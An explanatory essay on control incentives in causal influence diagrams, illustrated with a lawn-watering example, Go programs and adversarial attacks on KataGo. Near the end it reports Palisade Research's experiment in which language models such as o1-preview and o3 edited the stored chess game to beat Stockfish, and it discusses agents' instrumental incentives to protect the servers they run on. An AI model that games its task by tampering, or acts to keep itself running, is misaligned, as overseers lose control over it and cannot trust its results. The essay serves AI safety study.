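# Which control incentives an AI agent needs to perform well, and which make it unsafe

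## What a control incentive is and how a causal diagram shows one

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. It has a control incentive on a part of its environment when influencing that part helps it reach the goal. For example, a program that plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, has a control incentive on the survival of its stones, and no program could play well without one. An incentive to protect the servers it runs on would also be a control incentive, because the program can't win games if someone switches it off, but its designers would not want it to have that incentive.

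Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as computing resources or staying switched on. Writers on AI safety call such means instrumental goals. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that the idea lacked a formal definition. The control incentive is an attempt to supply one. Researchers at Oxford and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it between 2019 and 2021, using methods from decision analysis, a field that helps people make better choices, and from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

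### Decisions, utilities and arrows

A causal influence diagram is a graph in which each node represents a variable and each arrow a direct causal effect. A decision node, by convention a rectangle, represents what the agent chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, represents the number the agent tries to maximize. All other nodes represent other features of the world. An arrow into the decision node also means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. The arrows cannot form a loop, so no variable can be among its own causes.

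Everitt, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain the idea with an example in which Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn. The sprinkler is the decision and the greenness of the grass is the utility. The weather affects both the grass and the forecast. Before deciding, Mr Jones reads the forecast and notices whether the newspaper arrived that morning. The diagram therefore has arrows from weather to grass and forecast, from forecast and newspaper to sprinkler, and from sprinkler to grass. Mr Jones learns nothing about the grass from the newspaper's arrival, so he can decide just as well by ignoring it. The arrow from newspaper to sprinkler is called "nonrequisite", and for most purposes an analyst can delete it.

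This kind of diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. To turn it into a model, we add the possible values of each variable, a function that sets each variable except the decision based on its causes and random noise, and the probabilities of the noise. The agent makes the decision using a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility in the model. Many models fit the same diagram, and it matters below whether a claim is about one of them or all of them.

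The numbers below are invented to make the later definitions easier to check. Half the days are sunny, half are rainy, and the forecast is always right. A new node, soil moisture, goes between the sprinkler and the grass. The soil is moist if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and the grass is green exactly when the soil is moist. Green grass is worth 10 to Mr Jones, and running the sprinkler adds 2 to the water bill, which he subtracts from his utility. His best policy is to water only on sunny days, which gives him 8 on a sunny day and 10 on a rainy one, or 9 on average.

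### From value of control to control incentive

Decision analysts have long asked what it would be worth to a decision-maker to set a variable that chance or nature now sets. They call the answer the value of control, and the idea goes back to work by Ross Shachter in 1986. A variable X has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

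where U is the utility, π ranges over policies, and g ranges over new functions for X that the agent may put in place of the old one. On the right stands the best the agent can do in the world as it is, and on the left the best it can do if it may also decide how X behaves. Carey gives the example of a player who earns 1 for guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Without control of the coin the player expects 0.5. With control the player always lays it heads up and earns 1, so the value of control is 0.5. By the same reckoning the weather is worth something to Mr Jones. If he could make it rain every day he would never need the sprinkler and would get 10 instead of 9.

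*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used this measure to define an incentive. An agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if the variable has positive value of control. The paper also proved a test that needs only the diagram. If no directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) leads from the variable to the utility once the nonrequisite arrows are deleted, the value of control is zero in every model that fits the diagram. The weather still has such a path. So does the forecast, through the sprinkler to the grass, and a more accurate forecast would let Mr Jones water more sensibly. The newspaper has none, because its only path begins with a nonrequisite arrow.

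The problem is that an agent can have an intervention incentive on a variable it cannot influence. The 2019 paper's running example is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count, with the user's fitness as its utility. The program has an intervention incentive on the tracker's firmware, because better firmware would make the step count more informative, even though its recommendations have no effect on the firmware in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that, taken literally, such an incentive leaves the agent with nothing to do, much as people might wish for weaker gravity. But they added that a model is often only an approximation of reality, and cited a 2014 demonstration that certain sequences of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code. Few people drawing a diagram of that game would have included an arrow from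 the player's buttons to the game's own program.

The value of controlling a variable is worth considering when deciding which parts of a system to guard, but it overpredicts behaviour, because an agent may be unable to influence the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation because that would win the game, even if the program has no means of bringing it about. This is true of every chess program in every position, so it doesn't help predict the next move. The paper therefore proposed a narrower notion, the control incentive, for variables that the agent has both a reason and a means to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) renamed it the "instrumental control incentive" because controlling the variable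 is a tool for gaining utility. Both names refer to the same idea, apart from small differences in how the papers state it.

### The definition

The new definition has to capture that the decision affects a variable and that the variable affects the utility, while setting aside the decision's other effects. It does this with a nested counterfactual, which is one hypothetical inside another. Carey and colleagues introduce the idea with a lecturer who considers putting a lecture online. Doing so changes attendance, and attendance changes how the students do in the test, but the online lecture may also affect the test results directly. To isolate the effect that runs through attendance, we work out what attendance would have been with the lecture online, and then ask how the students would do with that attendance if the lecture had stayed offline. In general, $X_d$ is the value that X would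 take if the agent chose the action d, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual action, and everything that does not depend on X, stayed the same.

There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some situation o that the agent might observe before choosing, and some alternative action d, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

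Suppose an agent already acts as well as it can, but X alone behaves as though the agent had done something else. If this changes the expected utility, the agent had a reason to care how its action affected X. This is the 2020 wording, while the 2021 paper fixes the situation o in advance and leaves the choice of d implicit.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues also explain control incentives by splitting the agent's decision into two copies. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it through every other channel. The agent has a control incentive on X if changing the first copy would change the agent's utility. Statisticians call this kind of effect a "natural indirect effect", the part of a treatment's effect that passes through a given intermediate variable, or mediator.

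On a sunny day, Mr Jones's optimal action is to water his lawn, which gives him a utility of 8. Suppose only the soil behaved as though he had left the sprinkler off. The grass would go brown, he would still pay the bill, and his utility would fall to −2, so he has a control incentive on soil moisture. Now suppose only the weather behaved as though he had left the sprinkler off. His utility would stay at 8, because the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. His utility would also stay the same for any other action and on any other day, so the weather has value of control but no control incentive. On rainy days the soil is moist whether or not he waters, so he has no influence on it. He still has a control incentive on soil moisture, because the definition only requires his influence to matter in some situation, and it does on sunny days.

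| Variable | Value of control | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 | No: the sprinkler does not affect it |
| Forecast | 0, since it is already perfect; more if it were unreliable | No: the sprinkler does not affect it |
| Newspaper | 0 | No |
| Soil moisture | 1 | Yes |
| Water bill | 1 | Yes |

Mr Jones also has a control incentive on the water bill. If he watered on a sunny day but was billed as though he had not, he would get green grass for free, and his utility would rise from 8 to 10. This counts because the definition requires only that the two utilities differ. He would like a lower bill, but he waters and raises it because green grass is worth the money. A control incentive is thus a consideration that bears on the agent's choice. Other considerations can outweigh it, so it does not by itself show which way the agent will push the variable.

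### Reading the incentive off the diagram

With full numbers, one can compute the two expectations and compare them, but the diagram gives much of the answer without numbers. Carey and colleagues proved in 2020, and Everitt and colleagues in 2021, that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The lawn diagram allows a control incentive on the soil, because a path runs from sprinkler to soil to grass. It allows none on the weather, because the weather's arrows all point away from it and so no path from the sprinkler reaches it.

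We can prove that no path means no incentive by considering the two ways the path can be missing. Either no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to the utility. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the agent does, so $X_d$ is just X, and substituting it into the model changes nothing. In the second, $X_d$ may differ from X, but changing X cannot affect the utility. The two expectations are therefore equal in both cases, for every policy and in every model that fits the diagram.

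One model in which the incentive appears is enough to prove the other direction. In this model, every variable takes the value 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is fixed at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal action is 1, which gives the agent a utility of 1. If X instead behaves as though the agent had chosen 0, the later variables on the path copy that 0, and the utility is 0. The expected utilities differ, so there is a control incentive on X.

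A diagram *admits* a control incentive on X when at least one set of numbers consistent with its arrows produces the incentive. The copying model is one such set, but it may look nothing like the real system, so the incentive may be absent in practice even when the diagram admits it. Suppose Mr Jones lived somewhere with rain every day. The arrow from sprinkler to soil would still belong in the diagram of the general situation, but watering would never change the soil, so he would have no control incentive on it. A missing path does rule the incentive out, whatever the numbers are. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it. He thinks a proof might follow the lines of a known result about statistical dependence: variables that a diagram allows to be dependent are dependent in almost every model. If the same holds for control incentives,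 cases like the rainy town are rare exceptions, but this is still a conjecture.

### Side effects and intentions

An agent can change a variable without having a control incentive on it. When Mr Jones waters the lawn he also wets the pavement, and on sunny days every optimal policy does so. But this is only a side effect, because nothing he values depends on the pavement. If the pavement alone stayed as it would have been without watering, his utility would be the same. Carey uses a wider term, *impact incentive*, that covers such side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable, relative to some baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves the variable by more than a chosen amount from where the baseline would leave it. The diagram test for an impact incentive is therefore looser. The decision must lead to both the variable and the utility, but the variable need not lie on a path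 from the decision to the utility.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent harms something as a means to its goal, removing the control incentive removes its reason to do so. If the harm is a side effect, it may continue, because the agent never had such a reason. One proposed remedy for side effects is to subtract a penalty from the agent's utility whenever the variable departs from its baseline. As Carey points out, this penalty gives the agent a new control incentive, to keep the variable where it was. Control incentives therefore include incentives to keep things unchanged, some of which designers introduce on purpose.

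Intention is closer to control incentive, and the two are easy to run together. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test for it in 2018, and Carey restates it as follows. Take the policy that the agent chose and some worse policy that it might have chosen. Now guarantee that X will turn out as it does under the chosen policy, whatever the agent does. If the worse policy then does at least as well as the chosen one did, the effect on X was what made the difference, and the agent intended to influence X by choosing as it did. (Where several variables are in play, the test applies to the smallest set that suffices.)

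The lawn example also shows how intentions differ from control incentives. On this account, an intention attaches to a choice of one policy over another, whereas a control incentive attaches to the optimal policies themselves. Mr Jones's policy earns 9 on average. Never watering earns 0 on sunny days and 10 on rainy ones, for an average of 5. If the soil were guaranteed to be moist, never watering would earn 10, more than his policy, so in preferring his policy to never watering he intended to keep the soil moist. If instead he had to pay the bill of 2 on every sunny day regardless, never watering would earn only 4. He therefore did not intend to run up the bill, although he has a control incentive on it. The result is different when his policy is compared with watering every day, which earns 8. Giving that policy the same bill as his would raise it to 9, matching his policy, while guaranteeing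 moist soil would not improve it. In that comparison, he intended to save water on rainy days.

Intention also differs from a control incentive because it depends on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on how the world is. A man who falsely believed that his sprinkler wetted the soil might intend to wet the soil, but he would have no control incentive on it. Carey also defines a second form of intention, which starts from the chosen policy and removes its influence on X. This form is closer to a control incentive. All of these notions require a directed path in the diagram from the decision through the variable to utility, so a missing path rules out both intention and a control incentive.

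### What a prediction from incentives assumes

Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentives predict behaviour imperfectly, and only for an agent that is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. A weak chess program has the same incentive to capture its opponent's queen as a strong one, but may not find a way to do it. The definition also covers only optimal policies, and a trained system may settle on a policy that is good but not optimal. Everitt and colleagues count incentives as one of several influences on behaviour, along with limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface through which the agent acts. The predictions should improve as agents become more capable, but no theorem supports this expectation.

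The method also assumes that we know the causal graph. This is less of a problem for artificial agents, because their designers choose what the agent observes and what earns it utility, and many of the arrows follow from those choices. The dangerous arrows are the ones nobody thought of, as with the Super Mario code. The absence of a path rules out a control incentive only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow. A fixed diagram is also poorly suited to a world whose causal relations change as events unfold.

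Even when all the physical facts are known, the answer can depend on where one draws the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, of a program that uses Q-learning, which means it learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the decision as aiming at the reward, the next state of the environment lies on the path from decision to utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on it. If it shows the decision as aiming at the estimate, the next state is off that path and counts only as a side effect. The program is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. A designer could therefore remove an unwelcome incentive from the diagram without changing anything in the world. Carey regards the problem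 as open, and it seems to me the most serious objection to the method, because drawing the arrows more carefully would not solve it.

Most of the theorems also concern one agent that makes one decision. Choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision, which covers many cases of repeated action, but then one can no longer say at which step an incentive arises. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has a control incentive on the second, but an agent that has set the first to 8 has none, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next. Other agents complicate the analysis further because they may change their behaviour in response. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control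 the environment, even though its only goal is a high score and it has no incentive to control the environment under the single-agent definition.

An agent with no control incentive on a variable may still change it if the variable has a proxy, which is another variable that moves with it and that the agent does have an incentive to control. Suppose a gardener is paid to wet the pavement, and the same sprinkler wets both the pavement and the lawn. He has no control incentive on the soil, but he will water the lawn on every dry day. For this reason, Carey and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that the lack of an incentive is meaningful in practice only when no other variable acts as a proxy.

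Some critics object to the nested counterfactual because measuring it requires assumptions that data cannot check. It combines the results of two incompatible actions in a single quantity, and no experiment can put an agent through both at once. Carey concedes the point for such quantities. The objection matters less for the test on the diagram, which rules incentives out without measuring anything, than it would for an attempt to estimate an incentive from observed behaviour.

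Such estimates would be useful because the diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues state that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. The lawn diagram admits incentives on both the soil and the bill, and we need the invented values of 10 and 2 to tell that the incentive on the soil is stronger on a sunny day. Similarly, if a diagram of a Go program admitted incentives on both its stones and its servers, it would not show which of them, if either, affected what the program did.

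The definition of a control incentive involves only policies, variables and a utility, so it doesn't distinguish incentives people want from ones they don't. Mr Jones welcomes both his incentive to keep the soil moist and his incentive to keep the bill down. A water company in a drought would welcome the second but not the first, and it would draw the same diagram. Similarly, a program that recommends posts to collect clicks has a control incentive on the clicks and, if its posts change what users think, on the users' opinions too. The diagram shows both incentives in the same way, so a person has to judge which is wanted, based on what they think the program is for.

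## Go programs: protecting stones but not servers

A Go program can lose a game because its stones die or because the machine it runs on crashes. Its designers want it to protect the stones and leave the machine to them. Programs built in the usual way do this without any rule about the machine, because their moves can affect the stones but not the machine. Go also lets researchers test how well a program acts on an incentive it has, which no diagram can show. Researchers have spent several years testing how well a very strong program protects its stones, and they found large gaps.

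### What AlphaGo learned from

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which proposes moves, to predict what human experts had played. A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. DeepMind used these games to train a value network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. In a match, the search used the policy network to choose which moves to explore further, and evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and fast simulated play to the end of the game.

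Not all of these parts were trained to win. The network that imitated experts learned to match their moves whether or not those moves won. The finished program used it to guide the search because it did this better than the copy trained on rewards. In a diagram of the imitating network alone, the utility would be the accuracy of its predictions, and no path would lead from the survival of its stones to that utility. But the relevant diagram here is of the whole program, whose search favours the moves that seem most likely to win.

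Later programs learned without the human games. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learns by playing against itself, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo's network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. Training pushes the first towards the moves that a search favoured, and the second towards the actual result of the game. A further output predicts which player will own each point of the board, so KataGo is trained directly to predict which stones will live. This output speeds up learning, but KataGo does not use it to choose moves.

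In simulated games, the rules of Go alone settle the result, so a diagram of the training needs only moves, board and result. In a real match the server matters too, because a program whose machine crashes forfeits the game:

$$\text{move} \longrightarrow \text{stones} \longrightarrow \text{result} \longleftarrow \text{server}$$

The program's utility is the result of the game. The diagram has a path from the server to the result, but none from the move to the server. A move is a choice of a point on the board, or a pass, and the server runs equally well whichever move the program picks. By the path test, the program can have a control incentive on the stones but not on the server.

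The missing arrow is too easy to take for granted. If a machine fails at random, it is more likely to fail during a longer game, and a program can choose moves that shorten the game. A program trained on matches in which crashes counted as losses could therefore learn to prefer quick wins. AlphaGo could not have learned this from its simulated games, because their results never depended on a crash.

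### One position in numbers

Suppose the program has a group of stones under attack and must choose between two moves. (The numbers are invented.) Defending the group saves it with probability 0.9, while playing elsewhere leaves it a 0.3 chance. The program wins with probability 0.8 if the group lives and 0.2 if it dies. Whatever the program plays, the server stays up with probability 0.99, and a crash forfeits the game. The chances of winning are then

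$$\text{defend: } 0.99\,(0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.7326$$

$$\text{play elsewhere: } 0.99\,(0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.3762$$

The optimal policy is to defend. To test for a control incentive on the stones, we keep that move but set the group's fate to what it would have been if the program had played elsewhere. The chance of winning falls from 0.7326 to 0.3762, so there is an incentive. The same test on the server doesn't change the chance of winning, because the server behaves the same way whichever move the program makes.

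The server still has value of control. If the program could make the server perfectly reliable, its probability of winning would rise by 0.0074, to 0.74. If it could guarantee the life of the group, that probability would rise by 0.0594, to 0.792, a gain about eight times as large.

Suppose a cautious designer removes all of the program's control incentives by giving it the same utility whatever happens on the board. No path then leads from the stones to the utility, so the program has no incentive to control them. But it is also indifferent between its two moves, and if it picks one at random, it wins with probability 0.554, down from 0.7326. This change makes the program no safer, because it already had no incentive to control the server.

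### When a move can reach the server

The server is out of reach only because neither of the program's two moves affects it. Suppose we add a third move that switches the program to a machine that never fails. Making this move uses up the turn, so the group stays undefended, and the program wins with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. That is slightly better than playing elsewhere and much worse than defending.

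The optimal policy is still to defend, so the program plays just as it did before, but it now has an unwanted control incentive on the server. If the program defended the group while the server alone behaved as though the program had secured the group, the chance of winning would rise from 0.7326 to 0.74.

If the server stays up with probability *r*, the program wins with probability 0.74*r* by defending its group and 0.38 by securing the server. Defending is better as long as *r* is above about 0.51, so the program would go on defending its stones even if the server crashed in almost half of all games. Below that point, it would secure the server and leave the group undefended.

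On both sides of this threshold, the program has control incentives on the stones and the server. Even when the server is so bad that the program secures it instead of defending the group, the program would still do better if the group fared as though defended. The two cases therefore can't be told apart by which incentives are present, although the program behaves in opposite ways in them.

A program can start acting on an outweighed incentive if doing so requires a smaller sacrifice. With the server at 0.99, securing it is worth at most 0.0074 to the program, and the third move loses far more than that by abandoning the group. But if another move secured the server and also defended the group, the program would prefer it as long as the group survived with probability above 0.888, compared with 0.9 under the best defence. If the move defended the group as well as the best defence does, the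 program would take it however small the gain from securing the server. Designers who rely on the wanted incentive being stronger are therefore also relying on the program having to sacrifice a lot to act on the unwanted one, and that can change when they give it new tools.

### Charging the program for its influence

An impact penalty, which lowers a program's utility whenever it changes things, could discourage the program from meddling with its server. But a penalty on every kind of influence would also apply to the stones. Suppose the program loses an amount *c* of utility whenever the group's fate differs from what it would have been if the program had played elsewhere. If every group that would survive undefended also survives when defended, then defending changes the group's fate in 60% of games, and the expected penalty is 0.6*c*. Defending raises the chance of winning by 0.3564,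 so once *c* exceeds 0.594, the program stops defending and wins about 38% of its games. A smaller penalty would not stop it from defending but would discourage other moves that gain less for the same amount of influence, so play would weaken gradually as *c* rose.

Penalizing the program only for changing the server's fate avoids most of this loss. With the original two moves the penalty never applies, since neither affects the server. With the third move available and a server that works half the time, securing the server wins with probability 0.38 and defending wins with probability 0.37. A penalty of just over 0.02 is enough to make the program defend its group again. This lowers its chance of winning by 0.01, which the designers can weigh against their concerns about the server.

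This works because the designers knew which variable to protect. A general penalty is attractive because it might prevent harms nobody had listed, but designers who want good play must still allow the program enough influence to defend its stones. In the example, defending a group changes whether it survives in 60% of games, while securing a server that already works 99% of the time changes whether it works in only 1%. If a single limit covers both kinds of influence and counts them equally, any limit loose enough to let the program defend its stones also lets it secure the server.

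The obvious remedy is to count some kinds of influence as larger than others. Attainable utility preservation does this by measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. A working server helps with almost any goal and a living group of stones with very few, so the measure might count influence over the server as larger, as designers would want. Sceptics have asked how a low-impact agent could beat people at a game while preserving their ability to beat it. The reply is that the penalty depends on how the agent models its world. If the agent models itself as a machine in the real world, playing one game on one computer, winning barely changes its ability to achieve other goals, so the penalty should be small. If its model contains only the Go board, the penalty for strong play may be heavy, and the designers would have to raise the amount of impact they allow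 until the program played as well as they liked.

I find this reply reasonable, but it means that the penalty does not itself separate wanted from unwanted control. In the model with only a board, there is no server to protect, so the penalty only weakens play. In the wider model, the penalty might restrain the program from securing its server, but only if the model includes the server and gives it enough weight. Carey recommends impact penalties where designers have a clear specification of how a variable should behave and want to prevent any drift from it. Designers can specify that a server should run when its operators want it to, but they can't write such a specification for stones, because whether a group should live or be sacrificed depends on the rest of the board, and working that out is the program's job.

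### A strong incentive and a weak defence

The numerical example assumes that the program finds its best move, which even strong programs sometimes fail to do. KataGo has the same incentive to keep valuable stones alive and plays far better than any human, but Wang and colleagues found a way to make it lose large groups that a beginner could learn to save.

They trained an adversary, an opponent built only to beat KataGo. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could also submit any position to a copy of KataGo's network and see which replies the network favoured, but it could not inspect the network's weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to predict its own moves and KataGo's to predict KataGo's. The copy of KataGo was frozen, so it did not learn from its losses. An untrained network loses every game to a strong one, so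 the adversary first played early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the game ends when both players pass, and a player gets no points for territory that contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed while they were still there, and the adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

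The researchers repeated the training against the protected program, and the second adversary learned to capture stones. It lures KataGo into forming a large group in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole group. It won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary is a poor player and loses to amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's and was directed at finding one weakness.

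For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often recognised the danger only one move before the ring died. By the definition, the incentive was present throughout, because KataGo would probably have won if the group had survived. But its estimates didn't reflect the threat to the group. This suggests that an agent can be what Carey and colleagues call smart enough in most positions but not in others. A Go expert on the Wang team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

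A program could also have an unwanted incentive but lack the skill to act on it. If it had moves that affected its server and never used them, the incentive might be weak or absent, or the program might not yet have learned how to use them.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. KataGo would have gained from a larger search budget, so the budget had value of control. But users set the budget and no move on the board changes it, so KataGo had no control incentive on it.

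### Repairs that did not hold

In December 2022, after an early version of the attack appeared, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, even when the network searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against a network searching 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

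In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The first three results in the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the other four from Tseng and colleagues. The table shows whether each defence held, but it can't be used to rank them, because the amount of search and the adversary's training differ between rows.

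| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
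| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 KataGo network had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network, but a retrained adversary still beat it. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It creates a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so the program had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

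For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. But the last adversary won 42% of its games against the last version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, and training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. Its win rate dropped to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so the defence gave some protection when the program searched deeply.

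The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this type of network learns a local rule for whether a group is alive, which breaks down on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that does not work outwards from small neighbourhoods. The program won two of three games against professionals. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of the top humans when it examines 32,768 positions per move. With twice that much search, it still lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring adversary.

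These defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and each worked against any fixed adversary but failed against adversaries that could keep learning. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Their tests ended in 2024 and do not cover any KataGo networks trained since.

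These failures occurred because KataGo could not detect that the ring was in danger, and several rounds of training aimed at this weakness did not reliably fix it. A wrongly chosen goal cannot explain the failures. The reward for winning gave KataGo the incentive its designers wanted, and saving the ring would have helped it win.

### Opponents that learn

The worked example treats the opponent as part of the environment, so the 0.9 and 0.3 chances that the group survives already account for the opponent's replies. According to Everitt and colleagues, the single-agent test is appropriate when nothing else adapts to the change under consideration. The attacks on KataGo met this condition because each adversary trained against a frozen copy. KataGo's replies were therefore part of the adversary's environment, and the adversary had both the means and a reason to influence them.

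In self-play, the opponent is a version of the same program and improves along with it. Suppose the opponent learns that the program always defends this group, and so stops attacking it. The group then survives whether or not the program defends it, so there is no control incentive on the group in those games. The arrows in the diagram are the same as before, and only the numbers have changed. If the program stopped defending, the attacks would presumably return, and so would the incentive. An incentive can therefore shape a policy during training but be absent from the games that the policy produces.

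Carey expects that going from one agent to several will change the results in both directions. Assuming that the opponent always plays a best reply limits how it can behave, which may rule out incentives that the single-agent test leaves open. But an opponent that learns the program's policy and responds to it creates channels of influence that the original diagram lacks. For example, if an opponent knew that the server often fails late in the evening, it might prolong the game whenever the program's style of play made this easy. Then, even though no single move affects the server directly, the program's choice of style would affect whether the server kept running until the end of the game.

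Self-play may also explain why KataGo never learned to protect its rings. Idealised self-play leads to play that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls short. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way discourages exploration. If both players misjudge rings, neither punishes the other, and the reward for winning never corrects the mistake. Tseng's and Wang's teams both propose training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Wang and colleagues warn that training with populations would take more computing than self-play.

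## Language models playing chess with access to the computer

A Go program cannot use its moves to tamper with the computer it runs on. In early 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had language models play chess by typing commands on the computer that stored the game. The models could also use commands to alter the stored game, and some did.

### The experiment

The opponent was Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human or any model in the study. According to TIME, which first reported the results, Palisade tested seven models between 10 January and 13 February: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. In the prompt, Palisade told each model to win against a powerful chess engine and did not forbid changing files. According to Fortune (2025), the models had access to a shell, a program that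 runs typed commands, so that they could enter their moves. They also had a scratchpad to reason in, which the researchers could read.

In one losing position, o1-preview wrote on its scratchpad that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the record of where the pieces stood, and Stockfish resigned.

An attempt to interfere counted whether or not it worked. R1 tried in 11% of its runs and never succeeded, while o1-preview tried in 37% and succeeded in 6%. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the figures from an August 2025 revision of the study, which added o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table combines both accounts.

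| Model | Runs with an attempt to interfere, without a hint |
|---|---|
| o3 | 88% |
| o1-preview | 37%, or 36% in the revision |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% (February figure) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Some |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None, but both tried after a hint |
| o1, o3-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview | None |

The hint was a change to the prompt that emphasized the opponent's strength. According to the Chess.com article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, even adding the single word "powerful" to describe Stockfish made models interfere more often.

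The zeros for o1 and o3-mini are hard to interpret. Palisade's research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, told TIME that OpenAI may have tightened the models' safeguards. But Ward notes that runs with these two models broke down unusually often, so the models may not have got far enough to try. The figure for o1-preview also depends on when Palisade ran the tests. The rate was higher in early runs and then dropped, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it. The researchers left out the early runs.

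### The added path

To draw the diagram, we need a separate node for changes to the stored game that do not come from legal moves. Call them edits. The diagram then has two branches:

$$\text{command} \longrightarrow \text{pieces} \longrightarrow \text{stored game} \longrightarrow \text{result}$$

$$\text{command} \longrightarrow \text{edits} \longrightarrow \text{stored game}$$

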